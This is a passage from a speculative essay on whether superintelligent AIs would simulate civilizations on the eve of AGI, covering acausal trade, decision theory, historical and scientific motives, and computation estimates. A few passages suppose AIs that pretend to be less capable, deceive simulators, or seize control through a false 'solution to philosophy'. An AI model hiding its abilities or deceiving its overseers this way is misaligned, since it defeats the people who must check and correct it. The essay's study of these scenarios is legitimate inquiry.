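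Some people on the forums draw a much stronger conclusion from ECL. They argue that civilizations should spend a significant proportion of their resources simulating one another's turning points, because knowing the values other civilizations arrive at makes it possible to trade with them. (They were trying to explain why anyone would find themselves living at such a time, which would also require these simulations to hold a significant share of all future minds.) It's plausible that this knowledge makes trade possible, but it doesn't follow that civilizations should spend so much to get it. In the example of the ten AIs, trade is worth a great deal, but a hundred simulations capture nearly all of the gain. Heavy spending would make sense only if each simulation took a lot of resources, or if very many rare goals were worth finding. And if biology determines most of what a species wants,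 fewer simulations would need to include a turning point.

### Would such different minds decide alike?

ECL works only if the decisions of distant agents correlate, and no one can measure whether they do. Oesterheld's case depends on an agent's method of making decisions being independent of its goals. If it is, a paperclip AI and a protector of sentient beings could reason identically about cooperation. Oesterheld concedes that human decisions may correlate less with those of AIs than with those of other evolved beings. AIs' decisions may correlate more with one another's, and acausal reasoning is more relevant to AIs because their code can be read and copied.

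Cooperation can be worthwhile even if the AIs' choices are only weakly correlated. Suppose a million other AIs share an AI's goal and another million have a different goal. Each can produce 1 unit for its own goal or 3 units for the other. If the AI helps the other goal, that is evidence that the AIs with that goal help in return, but also that the AIs that share its own goal spend their resources on the other one. Say this evidence makes each AI with the other goal 0.5 percentage points more likely to help, and each AI with the same goal 1 point more likely. On average, the AI's goal then gains 15,000 units and loses 10,001, including the 1 unit the AI gave up itself. If the first figure is only 0.3 points, its goal gains 9,000 units, which is less than it loses.

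In a large universe, then, whether the AI should cooperate depends mainly on how strongly AIs with other goals are correlated with it, relative to AIs that share its goal. Its own sacrifice and the overall strength of the correlation hardly matter. Here, cooperation is worthwhile only if the ratio of the first correlation to the second is above a third. The ratio could be lower if an AI's goals and reasoning tend to come together, perhaps because the same training produced both.

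Oesterheld thinks it's possible that cooperating makes some other agents less likely to cooperate, but that this can't be common. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so the agents in a large group can't all be opposites of each other.

A more basic objection is that an AI has no reason to cooperate with distant strangers because its choice has no effect on them. Causal decision theory judges acts only by what they cause, and Oesterheld acknowledges that many professional philosophers accept it. An AI that followed it would see reason to cooperate with copies it makes in the future, but not to help aliens it can't affect. So whether an AI has a reason to take part in ECL depends on its decision theory, whereas almost any ambitious AI has a reason to forecast rivals it may meet.

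Simulations could show an AI what distant AIs want, but they could also remove its reason to cooperate with them. An AI's choice is evidence about what the others choose only as long as it doesn't already know. If its simulations revealed exactly how distant AIs behave, cooperating would give it no new evidence, and it might as well keep its resources. Oesterheld argues that a rational agent should therefore commit to cooperating before it looks, so that others who reason alike make the same commitment. Oesterheld expects that AIs will probably think of this before they can predict others in such detail.

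### Which of the endless possible minds count?

In a big enough universe, nearly every possible AI exists somewhere. For any AI that would reward a trader for making paperclips, there may be another that would reward it for melting them down. Unless some of these AIs count for more than others, the trader has no reason to do anything.

The usual proposal is to give more weight to more common kinds of AI. Alexander's post adopts the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every consistent mathematical structure exists and that simpler ones exist to a greater degree. A superintelligence would then model the simplest universes first and trade with the AIs it found there. Simulated histories would supply the weights more directly, since an AI that appears in 5 per cent of them would get a weight of 5 per cent.

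Those percentages depend on which starting conditions the AI chooses to simulate. For distant parts of its own universe, it can base those conditions on the stars and planets it observes, assuming conditions are similar further away. It has no such evidence about universes with other laws, so however many simulations it ran, the weights it gave those universes would come from its assumptions. The reasoning is therefore much stronger for AIs in distant parts of its own universe than for AIs in other universes.

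Too many traders can also eliminate the gains from trade. In the cookie trade, an AI has a limited amount of influence to give away, so each alien's share gets smaller as more aliens make cookies. Bostrom calculates that with enough of them, a share shrinks to the influence used in making one cookie, and the trade benefits nobody. There is also a free-rider problem. If many AIs want cookies of many kinds, the one our AI wants will probably get made anyway, so it has no reason to trade for it. Bostrom proposes making the AI care only about the N closest alien AIs, where closeness could include similarity, and count only cookies that an alien made specifically to trade with it. Under a limit like the N closest, the trader would need to study a small neighbourhood in detail, not the full range of possible minds.

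Oesterheld also considers the objection that we can never be sure enough of anyone else's values to spend resources on them, and replies that the same uncertainty applies to how common our own values are. People on Earth already disagree widely about what matters, so nobody has much reason to assume their own goal is typical.

### Would a good bargain include so many unpleasant histories?

The years before superintelligence may be frightening and miserable, and an accurate simulation of them might contain people who suffer as much as real ones. Some forum commenters doubt that AIs bargaining with one another would choose to gather information this way. They expect a good agreement to call for as few of these simulations as possible, and they doubt that it would need many.

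The objection is strongest where extra simulations add little. If the ten AIs' agreement counts the suffering in each simulated history as a loss of 0.001 units, the first hundred simulations lose 0.1 units and gain 35.8, so the AIs would run them. The next nine hundred lose 0.9 units and gain 0.2. The AIs would do best to stop at about 150. Even a mild dislike of these simulations would cut the number from thousands to hundreds, but only a strong dislike would cut it to a handful.

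A paperclip AI has no such dislike of its own. It would run fewer simulations only to please trading partners who object to them, and how much those partners could ask for depends on how many of them there are and what they offer. Each AI has to run its own sample, so even if each agreed to run only 150, there would be a great many simulated histories in total.

The programmer Paul Almond, whom Oesterheld quotes at length, considered the simulators' own interest. A civilization that decides against running simulations gains evidence that similar civilizations decide the same, and so that it isn't in a simulation itself. Oesterheld points out that this may make little difference, because if any one civilization could run vastly more simulations than there are real civilizations, most people would be in simulations whatever the rest decided.

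Almond also suggested treating simulated people well, for example by giving them an afterlife, to make it more likely that one's own simulators do the same. A trader could provide an afterlife without distorting its results, because the afterlife would begin only after the trader had learned which AI the simulated history produced. Making the history itself gentler would change which AI it produced.

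## Would it simulate past civilizations for history, science or philosophy?

A superintelligence that had worked out it was alone would have no rivals to forecast, and one that followed causal decision theory would not trade with distant partners. Either might still want to study its own past or other civilizations.

In 2025, a veteran LessWrong writer listed six newer motives for running simulations, besides interest in ancestors: acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, research into how superintelligences are distributed, gathering philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism. The length of this list was one of four reasons the writer now cares roughly equally about influencing the world through simulated copies and through a copy in base reality. But these motives call for very different simulations, and several of them would lead to simulations with few people who seem to live just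 before AGI.

| Motive | Number of runs | Whose history | Where a run stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing its own past | A few hundred could do | Its own, as accurately as possible | When the episode ends |
| Finding out what caused an event | Hundreds or thousands for each question | Its own, with changes | When the event has or hasn't happened |
| Explaining an empty sky | Many | Any possible civilization's | Often long before AGI, sometimes well after |
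| Experiments on minds | Very many, mostly short | Only as much as the minds need | When the experiment ends |
| Gathering philosophy | Depends on how rare good philosophers are | Any civilization that thinks well | Before AGI |
| Entertainment | One or a few for each customer | Whatever the customer enjoys | When the customer leaves |
| Reviving the dead | One, if it works | The real one, exactly | It continues into an afterlife |

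### Replaying its own history

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson distinguished between historians using simulations to learn what actually happened and using them to learn how history would have gone under different conditions. A civilization's own AI transition is an obvious subject for both, since everything later depended on it.

To learn what happened, a simulator could run the past forward from a rough starting point and keep the runs that agree with the surviving records. Suppose the records answer 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain laboratory opened, and a run gets each one right half the time. Only about one run in a million will match on all 20, so 100 matching histories would take about 100 million runs. But if the simulator starts 200 runs, drops those that go wrong at each question and copies each survivor once, it ends with about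 100 matching histories for the computing needed for 200 runs. These histories aren't fully independent, since they descend from only fifteen or twenty of the original runs. So an accurate record may not require many simulations, if the method can produce matches at all.

The philosopher Preston Greene (2018) points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that one or a few simulations of the First World War are enough for entertainment, but finding out what caused the war requires varying the conditions over a very large number of runs and looking for trends. If war breaks out in 60 per cent of the runs that include the assassination at Sarajevo and in 50 per cent of the runs that don't, a historian needs roughly 400 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If the gap is one percentage point, the historian needs roughly 40,000 of each. A historian with a thousand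 such questions would create a great many simulated people, but most of them would live around 1914 and never encounter AI. Only questions about the AI transition itself would require continuing the runs up to AGI.

Runs that continued for other reasons might stop there anyway. Once simulated people start running simulations of their own, the original computer has to run those too. Greene thinks the simplest response is to shut the run down, because changing the physics or the psychology to prevent this would spoil the experiment. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) expected a future society to run many realistic historical simulations and to end each one when the technology for making them became widely available, which Jenkins put at about 2050.

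Hanson guessed that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be for entertainment. Their number would then depend on the number of customers, and each simulation could be small. Hanson's example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest, that lasts a night and includes little beyond the building. A superintelligence that had replaced its makers might have no customers. Simulations to revive the dead would also require that the makers still exist, or that the AI cares about them. They would have to recreate the real past, because simulating a merely possible civilization wouldn't bring anyone back. Turchin and colleagues think one full simulation of the world might be enough to revive the dead if the AI did it correctly.

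### Would anyone bother?

Lermen's doubt applies to all the historical motives. Lermen argues that a superintelligence would run ancestor simulations only if they were useful and it had no better way to get the same benefit. In Lermen's view, it wouldn't run them just because they used a tiny share of its resources, in the same way that Lermen would never collect thousands of stones and arrange them in prime-numbered piles, however rich Lermen became.

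A commenter replied that humans are far more complex than the first living things and would still be very interested in simulating how life began. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would find us too primitive to study. But biologists who study the origin of life mainly want to know what chemistry can produce it. Given the computing power, they would simulate many pools and vents, stop each run when something began to copy itself, and seldom care which molecule did it first on Earth. A superintelligence with the same attitude would study how intelligent species come to build AI, and human history would be one example among many. A paperclip maximizer might also lack human curiosity, in which case it would run these simulations only if it expected to use what it learned.

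In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why anyone would run such simulations in large numbers, and why a research project would simulate a whole world instead of a small region for a short time. A defender of the simulation argument can reply that nobody knows, and that the argument survives with a lower probability as long as there is some chance that someone would run them. Godfrey-Smith thinks the missing motive weakens the argument more than that. The argument starts from our own picture of the world, including what intelligent agents are likely to want, and concludes that most minds like ours are wrong about where they are. If we don't know the motive, our picture no longer supports that conclusion, and we are left with the thought that something strange might be going on.

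Even a civilization that cares about its past may care less and less about any one part of it. Hanson, in *Sim Argument Confidence*, judges from today's stories and games that interest in an era falls faster, as one looks further back, than population does. During the farming era, population roughly halves with each millennium back, but there is far less than half as much interest in the year 500 as in 1500. *Fading Past Blocks Simulation Argument*, a post on Hanson's blog, turns this into a formula. Population grows exponentially, a constant fraction a of all people are simulated ancestors, and the share of those simulations devoted to a given era shrinks b times as fast as population grows. If b is above 1, the ratio of simulated to real people from our era is

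F = a × b / (b − 1)

and the chance that a person who seems to live now is simulated is F / (F + 1). If a tenth of all people are simulated ancestors and b is 1.2, F is 0.6 and the chance is 3 in 8. If one person in a thousand is a simulated ancestor, the chance is about 0.6 per cent.

Hanson concludes that we are most likely not simulated ancestors, but the result depends heavily on b. With a still at a tenth and b at 1.01, the chance that we are simulated is 91 per cent. If b is 1 or less, the number of simulations of our era keeps rising for as long as growth continues. Interest in past eras may also not fade smoothly. A commenter on *Sim Argument Confidence* checked Google search data and found ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece about as popular as the Renaissance and the First World War.

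Some events may also keep a fixed share of attention however much time passes. Another commenter on Hanson's blog argued that a physics textbook written in a billion years will still have to describe protons, and a history of science will still have to cover the people who discovered them. An AI transition would deserve a permanent place at least as much. The post's author answered that little of the effort that goes into history goes into detailed simulations. A textbook can describe a discovery without simulating the people who made it. One forum writer who expects many simulations of the AI transition still thinks that ancestor simulations might account for less than a trillionth of all measure, far less than simulations for science and trade.

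Fear of being switched off might also discourage civilizations from running simulations. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris builds on Greene's point about nesting. A civilization that can't rule out being simulated has to consider that its simulators might switch it off if its own simulations, or those its simulated people create, use more computing power than the simulators are willing to supply. Harris concludes that civilizations that want to survive will avoid creating complex simulations with conscious inhabitants. Harris allows that they might want such simulations for intelligence purposes, but suspects that shorter histories without conscious beings would do as well.

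This gives a civilization a reason for caution, but the reason is weaker for an AI that cares about how much it achieves. If it is in base reality, it may control millions of galaxies. If it is in a transition simulation, it controls nothing outside the simulation, which will probably end soon whatever it does. Such an AI therefore has the most to gain by acting as if it is in base reality.

### Explaining an empty sky

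The interest in origins that Lermen's critic described could also have a scientific use. Turchin and colleagues describe Fermi simulations, which a civilization that sees no aliens would run to estimate how other possible civilizations are distributed. Some of these simulations would test particular disasters. For example, the simulators might set up a world with two hostile nuclear powers and count how often they fight a war from which the civilization never recovers.

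Turchin and colleagues see no practical difference between these simulations and those that an AI descended from us would run to study its origins, but the two overlap at most near the end of the history they simulate. The number of civilizations in a region is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chances that life starts on one, that it leads to a technological species, and that the species lasts long enough to spread. An AI might think that the chance of life starting is between one in a thousand and one in 10^30, and that the chance of lasting is between 10 and 90 per cent. Learning the chance of lasting would change its estimate of how many neighbours it has by a factor of nine at most, while learning the chance of life starting could change it by a factor of 10^27. The AI can't learn much about how often life starts from its own planet, because every civilization that asks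 lives on a planet where life began. It should therefore spend most of its effort on chemistry and early evolution, which involve no people.

The simulations would focus mainly on histories like ours only if life and intelligence turned out to be common, because the sky would then be empty only if something stopped civilizations from spreading. Those simulations would end in a catastrophe or continue past AGI, since an AI that never leaves its planet would also explain an empty sky.

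### Experiments on minds

One forum commenter noted that an experimenter could make an artificial mind sincerely believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, which isn't possible with a person. The experimenter could train a language model only on texts written before the battle, add invented newspaper reports of a French victory, and ask it to forecast the future of Europe. The commenter also imagined a thousand copies of a great mathematician who are certain that the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, and a thousand who are certain that it is false. After centuries of subjective time, the two groups would meet and attack each other's work. The commenter suggested that experiments like these might lead someone to run "tons" of ancestor simulations.

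Another participant proposed using simulated history to measure how much each scientist contributed. One possible measure is the Shapley value, which averages the difference a person makes over all the groups of other people who might have been present. With 20 scientists there are 2^20 possible groups, or about a million, and each would need several runs because chance events affect the outcome. Sampling the groups would give a good estimate with far fewer runs, but this is still one of the few historical questions that could require thousands of simulations of the whole history.

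Most of these experiments need only a mind with certain beliefs and enough surroundings to keep it from noticing that the beliefs are false, not a whole history. Even this may be hard to arrange. A third commenter doubted that experimenters could keep the truth out, because the AI that wrote the false newspapers would know who really won and might leave traces of it. Experimenters also have no particular reason to place their subjects just before AGI, unless they are studying how people reason about AI.

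### Watching others do philosophy

A superintelligence might still be poor at philosophy, because the makers of an AI can easily grade its proofs and programs but may be unable to tell whether it is right about ethics. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared simulating ancestors for their intellectual work to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines use humans as a source of power. (Godfrey-Smith objects that the machines in the film would have to feed the humans.) The writer who later drew up the 2025 list of motives disagreed, arguing that a civilization with plenty of computing power and no idea how to do philosophy might simulate a few others that seem good at it and take their results.

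The sceptic asked why such a civilization wouldn't simply copy a philosopher, which would involve fewer parts that the simulators don't understand. The writer replied that philosophical progress may take a whole civilization, because the people who make it depend on others to motivate and correct them. A copied philosopher in strange surroundings would also know that the work was for someone else, and might try to deceive the simulators. People on what seems to be their own planet want to solve philosophy for themselves.

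The sceptic next worried that simulating a civilization like ours is unsafe, because it is on its way to building AI that could give naive simulators a false "solution to philosophy" and so take control of them. The writer would stop the simulation before that point, and would choose civilizations that reflect for a long time using biological brains and ordinary language, which the simulators could follow. The sceptic pointed out that simulators this cautious would have stopped our world when it built its first computers, but it was apparently still running with the almost human-level AI of 2024. The writer thought the simulators could wait until an honest solution had become very unlikely, since they can see inside every simulated computer. The sceptic doubted that they could tell a stupid AI from one that was pretending to be stupid.

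Neither side explained how the simulators would recognise a good answer. The writer raised this problem as an objection to using copied philosophers, who might sincerely claim to have solved philosophy when their answer was nonsense, and admitted that choosing a civilization involves a similar difficulty. The sceptic concluded that if the simulators know what makes a civilization good at philosophy, they should use that knowledge to build a philosopher. The simulators could partly avoid the problem by running many unrelated species and looking for conclusions that most of them reach, although evolved species might share the same mistakes. The number of runs would depend on how often a civilization reflects for long enough. If one in 10,000 does, getting 100 independent answers would take a million runs, and the simulators would give up on nearly all of those civilizations, perhaps including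 some that rushed to build AI.

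## Why run whole histories when it could reason about the outcome?

A superintelligence could try to learn what kinds of AI arise elsewhere without simulating the civilizations that build them. It could reason about what every very capable agent would do, or simulate only the AIs themselves. It could also build a statistical model, as an insurer forecasts accidents without following any particular driver. A fourth method, simulating evolved species until they build AGI, is the only one that requires simulated people who believe they live before AGI.

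### What it could work out by thinking

Some behaviour depends very little on an agent's goals. For example, two AIs might both claim ten galaxies on their common border. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, but would use up four galaxies' worth of resources fighting it. Fighting is therefore worth one galaxy to each on average, while splitting the ten is worth five. If both know the odds and want as many galaxies as they can get, they will split them, and nobody needs to know how either AI came about to predict this. If most encounters are like this, superintelligences are predictable to one another, as *Our Reality* concedes they may be.

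But the prediction depends on the AIs' goals. An AI that cares only about planets with life might trade nine galaxies for the one that has them, and an AI that considers its neighbour's existence an evil might fight even if fighting left it with fewer resources. Game theory can work out how agents with given goals will behave, but the simulator has to learn what those goals are some other way.

A commenter on *Our Reality* doubted that simulated histories could show what a superintelligence would be like, because it would go on changing long after the point where a simulation has to stop. The commenter compared this to studying human psychology by looking at the single-celled organisms from which humans evolved. The objection seems right about abilities, since two civilizations will probably both have technology close to the limits of physics by the time they meet, whatever their early history.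 Goals may last longer. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop its successors from wanting anything else, since they would make fewer paperclips, whereas single-celled organisms couldn't plan what their descendants would want. A simulation that ends at AGI is therefore a good way to learn about superintelligences' goals if they protect those goals, but it won't help much if the goals drift.

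For trade between AIs that never meet, one forum writer, who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, thinks simulation is an inefficient tool. The AIs can avoid the endless regress of simulating each other by writing arguments about each other instead, and a short result called Payor's lemma shows how. Let x stand for "both AIs cooperate", and □ for "there is a proof that". Each AI adopts the policy of cooperating if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true, which in symbols is □x → x. Together, the two policies guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. The rest follows:

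1. If x is true, then □x → x is true, whatever □x says.
2. So anyone with a proof of x also has a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. The two policies give □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true.
6. By the policies again, x is true, and both AIs cooperate.

Neither AI has simulated anything, but each has to know that the other follows the policy. A critic of the post objected that searching for proofs may be too slow to be practical, and that nobody knows how to extend such arguments far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

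The same writer also argues that an AI should work out what the whole community of traders would approve of, rather than look for individual trading partners. The writer expects many of these norms to be simple, such as asking for consent before entering someone else's territory. Human moral philosophers have long done something similar without simulating anyone. If the writer is right, an AI could learn most of what it needs by thinking about the situation that all traders share. The critic replied that the norms may depend on circumstances nobody here knows about. For example, most civilizations might, for some reason, hate logarithmic spirals. Moral philosophy on Earth wouldn't reveal that, but a sample of histories might. So how much an AI needs to simulate depends on how many of its partners' wishes it can work out by reasoning, like the rule about consent, and how many depend on unknown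 circumstances, like the dislike of spirals.

A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* thinks abstract reasoning will probably provide most of the information that AIs use for acausal trade, but still expects a large number of simulations because every approach has diminishing returns. Some arithmetic supports this. If an AI estimates by reasoning alone that about half of its rivals are raiders, with a typical error of five percentage points, a sample of 100 simulated histories would be equally accurate. Matching reasoning with a typical error of one point would take 2,500 histories, and matching an error of a tenth of a point would take 250,000.

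An AI that reasons this well would learn almost nothing from its first thousand simulations, but 250,000 of them would still cut its error by about 30 per cent. That improvement is possible only if the simulations are accurate to about a tenth of a point, and an AI might well trust its theory more than its simulations of other species.

### Simulating the AIs themselves

If a superintelligence simulated AIs without simulating the species that made them, it would have to decide which AIs to simulate. There are 2^1,000,000 possible programs a million bits long, and almost all of them do nothing useful. *Our Reality* recommends starting from evolved species because they are less varied than AIs. A better reason is that a simulator that starts with ordinary planets and lets events take their course will see each kind of AI about as often as real planets produce it. Another commenter on *Our Reality*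 doubted that humans could come up with an AI that the simulators hadn't already thought of. That may be so, but the simulators would still have to find out how common each kind of AI is.

Simulating a mature superintelligence would also take far more computing power. If it ran on one of the planet-sized computers in Bostrom's estimate, simulating one second of it would take at least as many operations as simulating 67,000 complete human histories. Bostrom suggests that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case simulators would stop when a civilization was about to become posthuman. They could study a new AI with less computing power, before it had built many computers.

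Besides the risk that a simulated superintelligence affects the world outside, *Our Reality* warns that real superintelligences like it might treat the simulation as a hostile act. The post doesn't explain why, but an obvious reason is that a simulator could test threats on a captive copy of its rival until one worked.

Miller and Turchin's *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a letter to the supposed simulator of our world, describes the simulator's work as "cataloguing those births". To catalogue an AI's birth, the simulator has to let it happen. If it stops the simulation earlier to avoid the danger, it has to infer from the state of the laboratories what their AI would have wanted. That requires a theory of how methods of building AI lead to goals, and the simulator could develop much of that theory by building small AIs in many different ways, without simulating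 any history. It would then need histories only to learn which methods species tend to use.

Traders might have another reason to simulate particular civilizations in detail. A commenter on the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* pointed out that there are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so each trader can only base its trades on statistics from a sample. A civilization could then benefit from trade without giving anything in return, since few traders would ever simulate it in particular, and trade might break down. Another commenter replied that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Each could then reward only the civilizations it saw rewarding others.

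But an AI does its favours after taking control, so a simulation that stops at AGI wouldn't show whether it keeps a bargain. To check, the trader would still have to simulate a superintelligence. If traders can prove facts about each other's programs, they could check with less computation.

### Does biology settle what a species' AI will want?

Even a trader that has to learn about other species might not need their whole histories. One forum participant argued that most of what you need to know about a species to trade with it follows from its biology. On this view, humans are much the same animals as ever, despite how much they talk about their culture and past. A superintelligence that accepted this argument would spend its effort on simulating evolution and might skip the run-up to AGI.

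The same participant countered that the history of a technological society contains many patterns that break when people notice them. If investors learn that share prices rise every January, they buy in December and the pattern disappears. A laboratory that expects its rivals to be careful may decide that it has time to be careful too, or it may see a chance to get ahead. A convincing forecast of disaster may prevent the disaster. A model that extends past trends won't capture these reactions. Evolution may have more regularities that allow shortcuts, but the simulator might have to run the whole history of a technological species to find out how its values settle or whether it survives.

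A superintelligence could simulate the same species many times to measure how much the outcome depends on the species and how much on accidents of its history. Suppose two species are equally common and, overall, half of their AIs turn out to be raiders. The species explains all of this variation if one always produces raiders and the other never does, and none of it if each produces them half the time.

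| Species A produces raiders | Species B produces raiders | Share of variation due to species |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | never | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the top row, the simulator learns everything from one run of each species. In the third row, one species is more than twice as likely as the other to produce a raider, but history still accounts for five sixths of the variation. So biology could strongly influence a species' AI and the simulator would still have a good reason to run histories.

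An AI's goals should depend most on its makers' biology when the makers reliably give it the goals they intended. *Our Reality* argues that a simulator needs far fewer simulations of species wise enough to do this, because the AIs they can produce vary less. When makers fail, the AI's goals depend on which mistakes they made, which may depend on who was in charge and how rushed they were. The case for simulating whole histories is therefore strongest for species that build AIs they don't understand.

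### Cheap models and detailed ones

Another commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers don't simulate a car or an aircraft molecule by molecule. They use large-scale regularities, which reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude. Simulating the whole Earth in full detail seems just as wasteful if the aim is to learn what kind of AI humans would build. The same computers could run many more simulations if each were simplified, perhaps without any conscious beings, and these might predict the outcome well enough.

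People already build simplified societies. Harris starts from the fact that we can now simulate environments in which vast numbers of agents interact. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) mentions an early experiment that put 25 ChatGPT-controlled agents in a virtual social world. A superintelligence could presumably make much better models with the same approach.

A simulator might be able to forecast how often each outcome occurs with a model that takes little compute, even if nobody can predict a particular history without running it step by step. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that we exist because we are "computationally irreducible" in this way, and some very simple programs do seem to be. But unpredictable processes often have very predictable averages. For example, nobody can say where a particular molecule of air will be in a minute, but the pressure in the room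 is easy to calculate.

The superintelligence would need to check the simplified model. Its own past is only one history, so it would probably run some detailed simulations too. It could start a simplified run and a detailed run from the same conditions, record how often they disagree and in which direction, and use those differences to correct the average of an enormous number of simplified runs. The detailed runs would then only have to measure the disagreement.

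If the simpler model gives the wrong answer in one case out of twenty, about 500 detailed runs are enough for a typical error of one percentage point, instead of 2,500. If it is wrong in one case out of a thousand, about ten are enough. Simpler models could therefore replace most detailed histories, but an AI that checks its work would still run a few. It might run only parts of those, testing its model of an election or a laboratory by simulating a few weeks in detail, as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel without building the aircraft.

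A superintelligence might also obtain histories that others have already simulated. The post on acausal trade argues that people who simulate Earth for entertainment would sell what they learn to traders, who would then run fewer simulations. One commenter objected that people produce useful information by accident far more often than they sell it. Another noted that an entertainer might run an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result. A trader who relied on such histories would overestimate how often exciting things happen.

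### What one detailed history costs

Multiplied out exactly, Bostrom's estimate for all of human mental history is between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. It assumes the method that needs more computation, in which every person who ever lived has a detailed brain. At 10^42 operations per second, one history takes between 15 billionths and 15 millionths of a second. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erases one bit and the computer works at this limit, a history at the upper estimate uses about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a quarter of a second.

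The estimate leaves out the world around the brains because Bostrom expects simulating it to take little computation. The senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second, so supplying them takes at most about a millionth of the computation needed to run a brain. The simulator can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. On the surface, it may have to simulate large objects continuously, but it can fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks. If it makes a mistake, it can edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and try again.

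Readers of *Our Reality* argued about whether this would work. One thought that a simulator who wanted to fool people with a tree would have to make it hold up to their closest inspection, and would end up with something indistinguishable from a real tree. Another answered that people in dreams see trees they believe are real. A third pointed out that dreams and video games contain obvious cheats, and that physicists have found none in our world. Someone replied that a simulator could work out the details after the fact and alter memories where they didn't fit. That reply is hard to refute, but no observation would count against it.

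Cheating would be riskier in a simulation run for research, because editing a scientist's memory might lead the scientist to build a different AI. *Our Reality* predicts that glitches will appear only where they can't affect the result, so a friend who works at OpenAI should be less likely to notice one than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets.

Most of a simulated world takes little computation, but computers are an exception. Bostrom notes that a simulator may have to represent them continuously, down to their individual logic elements, because people build them to turn unobserved microscopic events into results they can check. He adds that simulating our machines may eventually take more computation than simulating our brains. At his lowest estimate of 10^14 operations per second per brain, simulating eight billion brains takes 8 × 10^23 operations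 per second. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15, so simulating 800 million such chips would take as much computation as the brains, even if the simulator ran their programs directly and ignored the logic elements. At his highest estimate for a brain, it would take 800 billion chips to match the brains. The last years before AGI may therefore take unusually large amounts of computation to simulate.

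A simulator could save far more computation by simulating fewer brains in detail. Turchin and colleagues consider simulations that give detailed minds only to people who could affect the outcome and use simple stand-ins for everyone else. They estimate that roughly a thousand people work on preventing global catastrophes. A simulation that also covered researchers, executives and politicians might need a million detailed minds.

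| Who has a detailed mind | Operations per history, upper figure | Histories per second on one planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has ever lived | 1.5 × 10^37 | 67,000 |
| A million people for 50 years | 1.5 × 10^32 | 6.7 billion |
| A thousand people for 50 years | 1.5 × 10^29 | 6.7 trillion |

If the simulator used the same amount of computing with each method, the number of detailed lives would be the same in every row, because it would run more histories with fewer people in each. But beyond some number, extra histories add almost nothing to a forecast. A simulator that wants a million histories will simulate 10^17 people by the first method and a billion by the third. It could reduce the computing further by letting histories share their early years. So the choice of method greatly affects the number of simulated people, even though all three methods take little computing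 by a superintelligence's standards.

The simulator can leave most people out only if it knows in advance who will matter, which isn't obvious. A schoolteacher may inspire the person who later runs the decisive laboratory. The simulator could begin with simple stand-ins and add detail whenever the outcome seemed to depend on one of them. Bostrom calls such stand-ins "shadow-people" and is unsure how much less computation they would need than real people, or whether anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

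### Would there be anyone inside?

Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer can be conscious if it reproduces the computational structure of a brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. He deliberately does not extend this assumption to everything that behaves like a human, so it doesn't cover imitations that use much less computation. His higher estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second, come from counting synapses and how often they fire. A commenter on *Our Reality* thought that 10^12, or perhaps a hundred times more, would be enough to capture how a person makes decisions. A simulator might learn everything it wants to know from such a model, and Bostrom's assumption gives no reason to think that the model would feel anything.

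Two commenters on *are we so good to simulate* disagreed about how detailed simulated minds would need to be. One proposed that simulators would use a low-detail world and high-detail minds. The other asked why the minds would need high detail, when chatbots can already pass for people and most individuals don't affect the broad course of history. The second commenter argued that low-detail minds wouldn't be conscious in the way we are, and that their number would give us no reason to think we are simulated.

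This is a serious objection to the idea that simulators would replay their own past, because they would have plenty of records from which to make imitations. It is weaker for species they have never met. A chatbot can imitate people because its makers trained it on an enormous amount of text that people wrote. Simulators would have no text from an unknown species, so they would first have to evolve working minds. After running a species in detail a few times, they could train imitations that need less compute and use them in all the later runs.

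Saad is more than 90 per cent confident that, without a catastrophe or strict regulation, people or the AIs that replace them will run thousands of large social simulations in the next century, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds and their interactions. Saad puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds become possible in that time at only about 60 per cent. If they do, Saad sees about a 25 per cent chance that nobody runs them in large numbers, mainly because humans might lose control to AIs that choose not to. Together, these rough figures make it slightly less likely than not that anyone runs large numbers of simulations with conscious people in them. Even if simulated conscious minds come to outnumber humans, Saad expects most large simulations to contain no conscious minds. A superintelligence with millions of years available could do things that people can't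 do in a century, but it would have the same reason to leave consciousness out if including it took extra computation and added no information.

Turchin and colleagues argue that if consciousness takes a lot of computing power to simulate and has no practical use, the most common simulations will be those that use the least computing power, and they will contain only characters who behave like people but experience nothing. Anyone who has experiences would then have evidence of being in the real world. Turchin and colleagues add that consciousness may be a side effect of computation, in which case a simulator couldn't leave it out to save computing power.

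So a superintelligence could have every motive the proposal describes, run a billion transition simulations, and produce no simulated people. N_I in Bostrom's formula would then be zero, because it counts only histories with people in them. But a small number of detailed runs makes a large difference. Say one civilization in a hundred both survives and runs transition simulations, and each of these checks its simpler models against 500 histories detailed enough to contain people. Then f_P · f_I · N_I is 5, and five sixths of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, however many simulations without people these civilizations also run.

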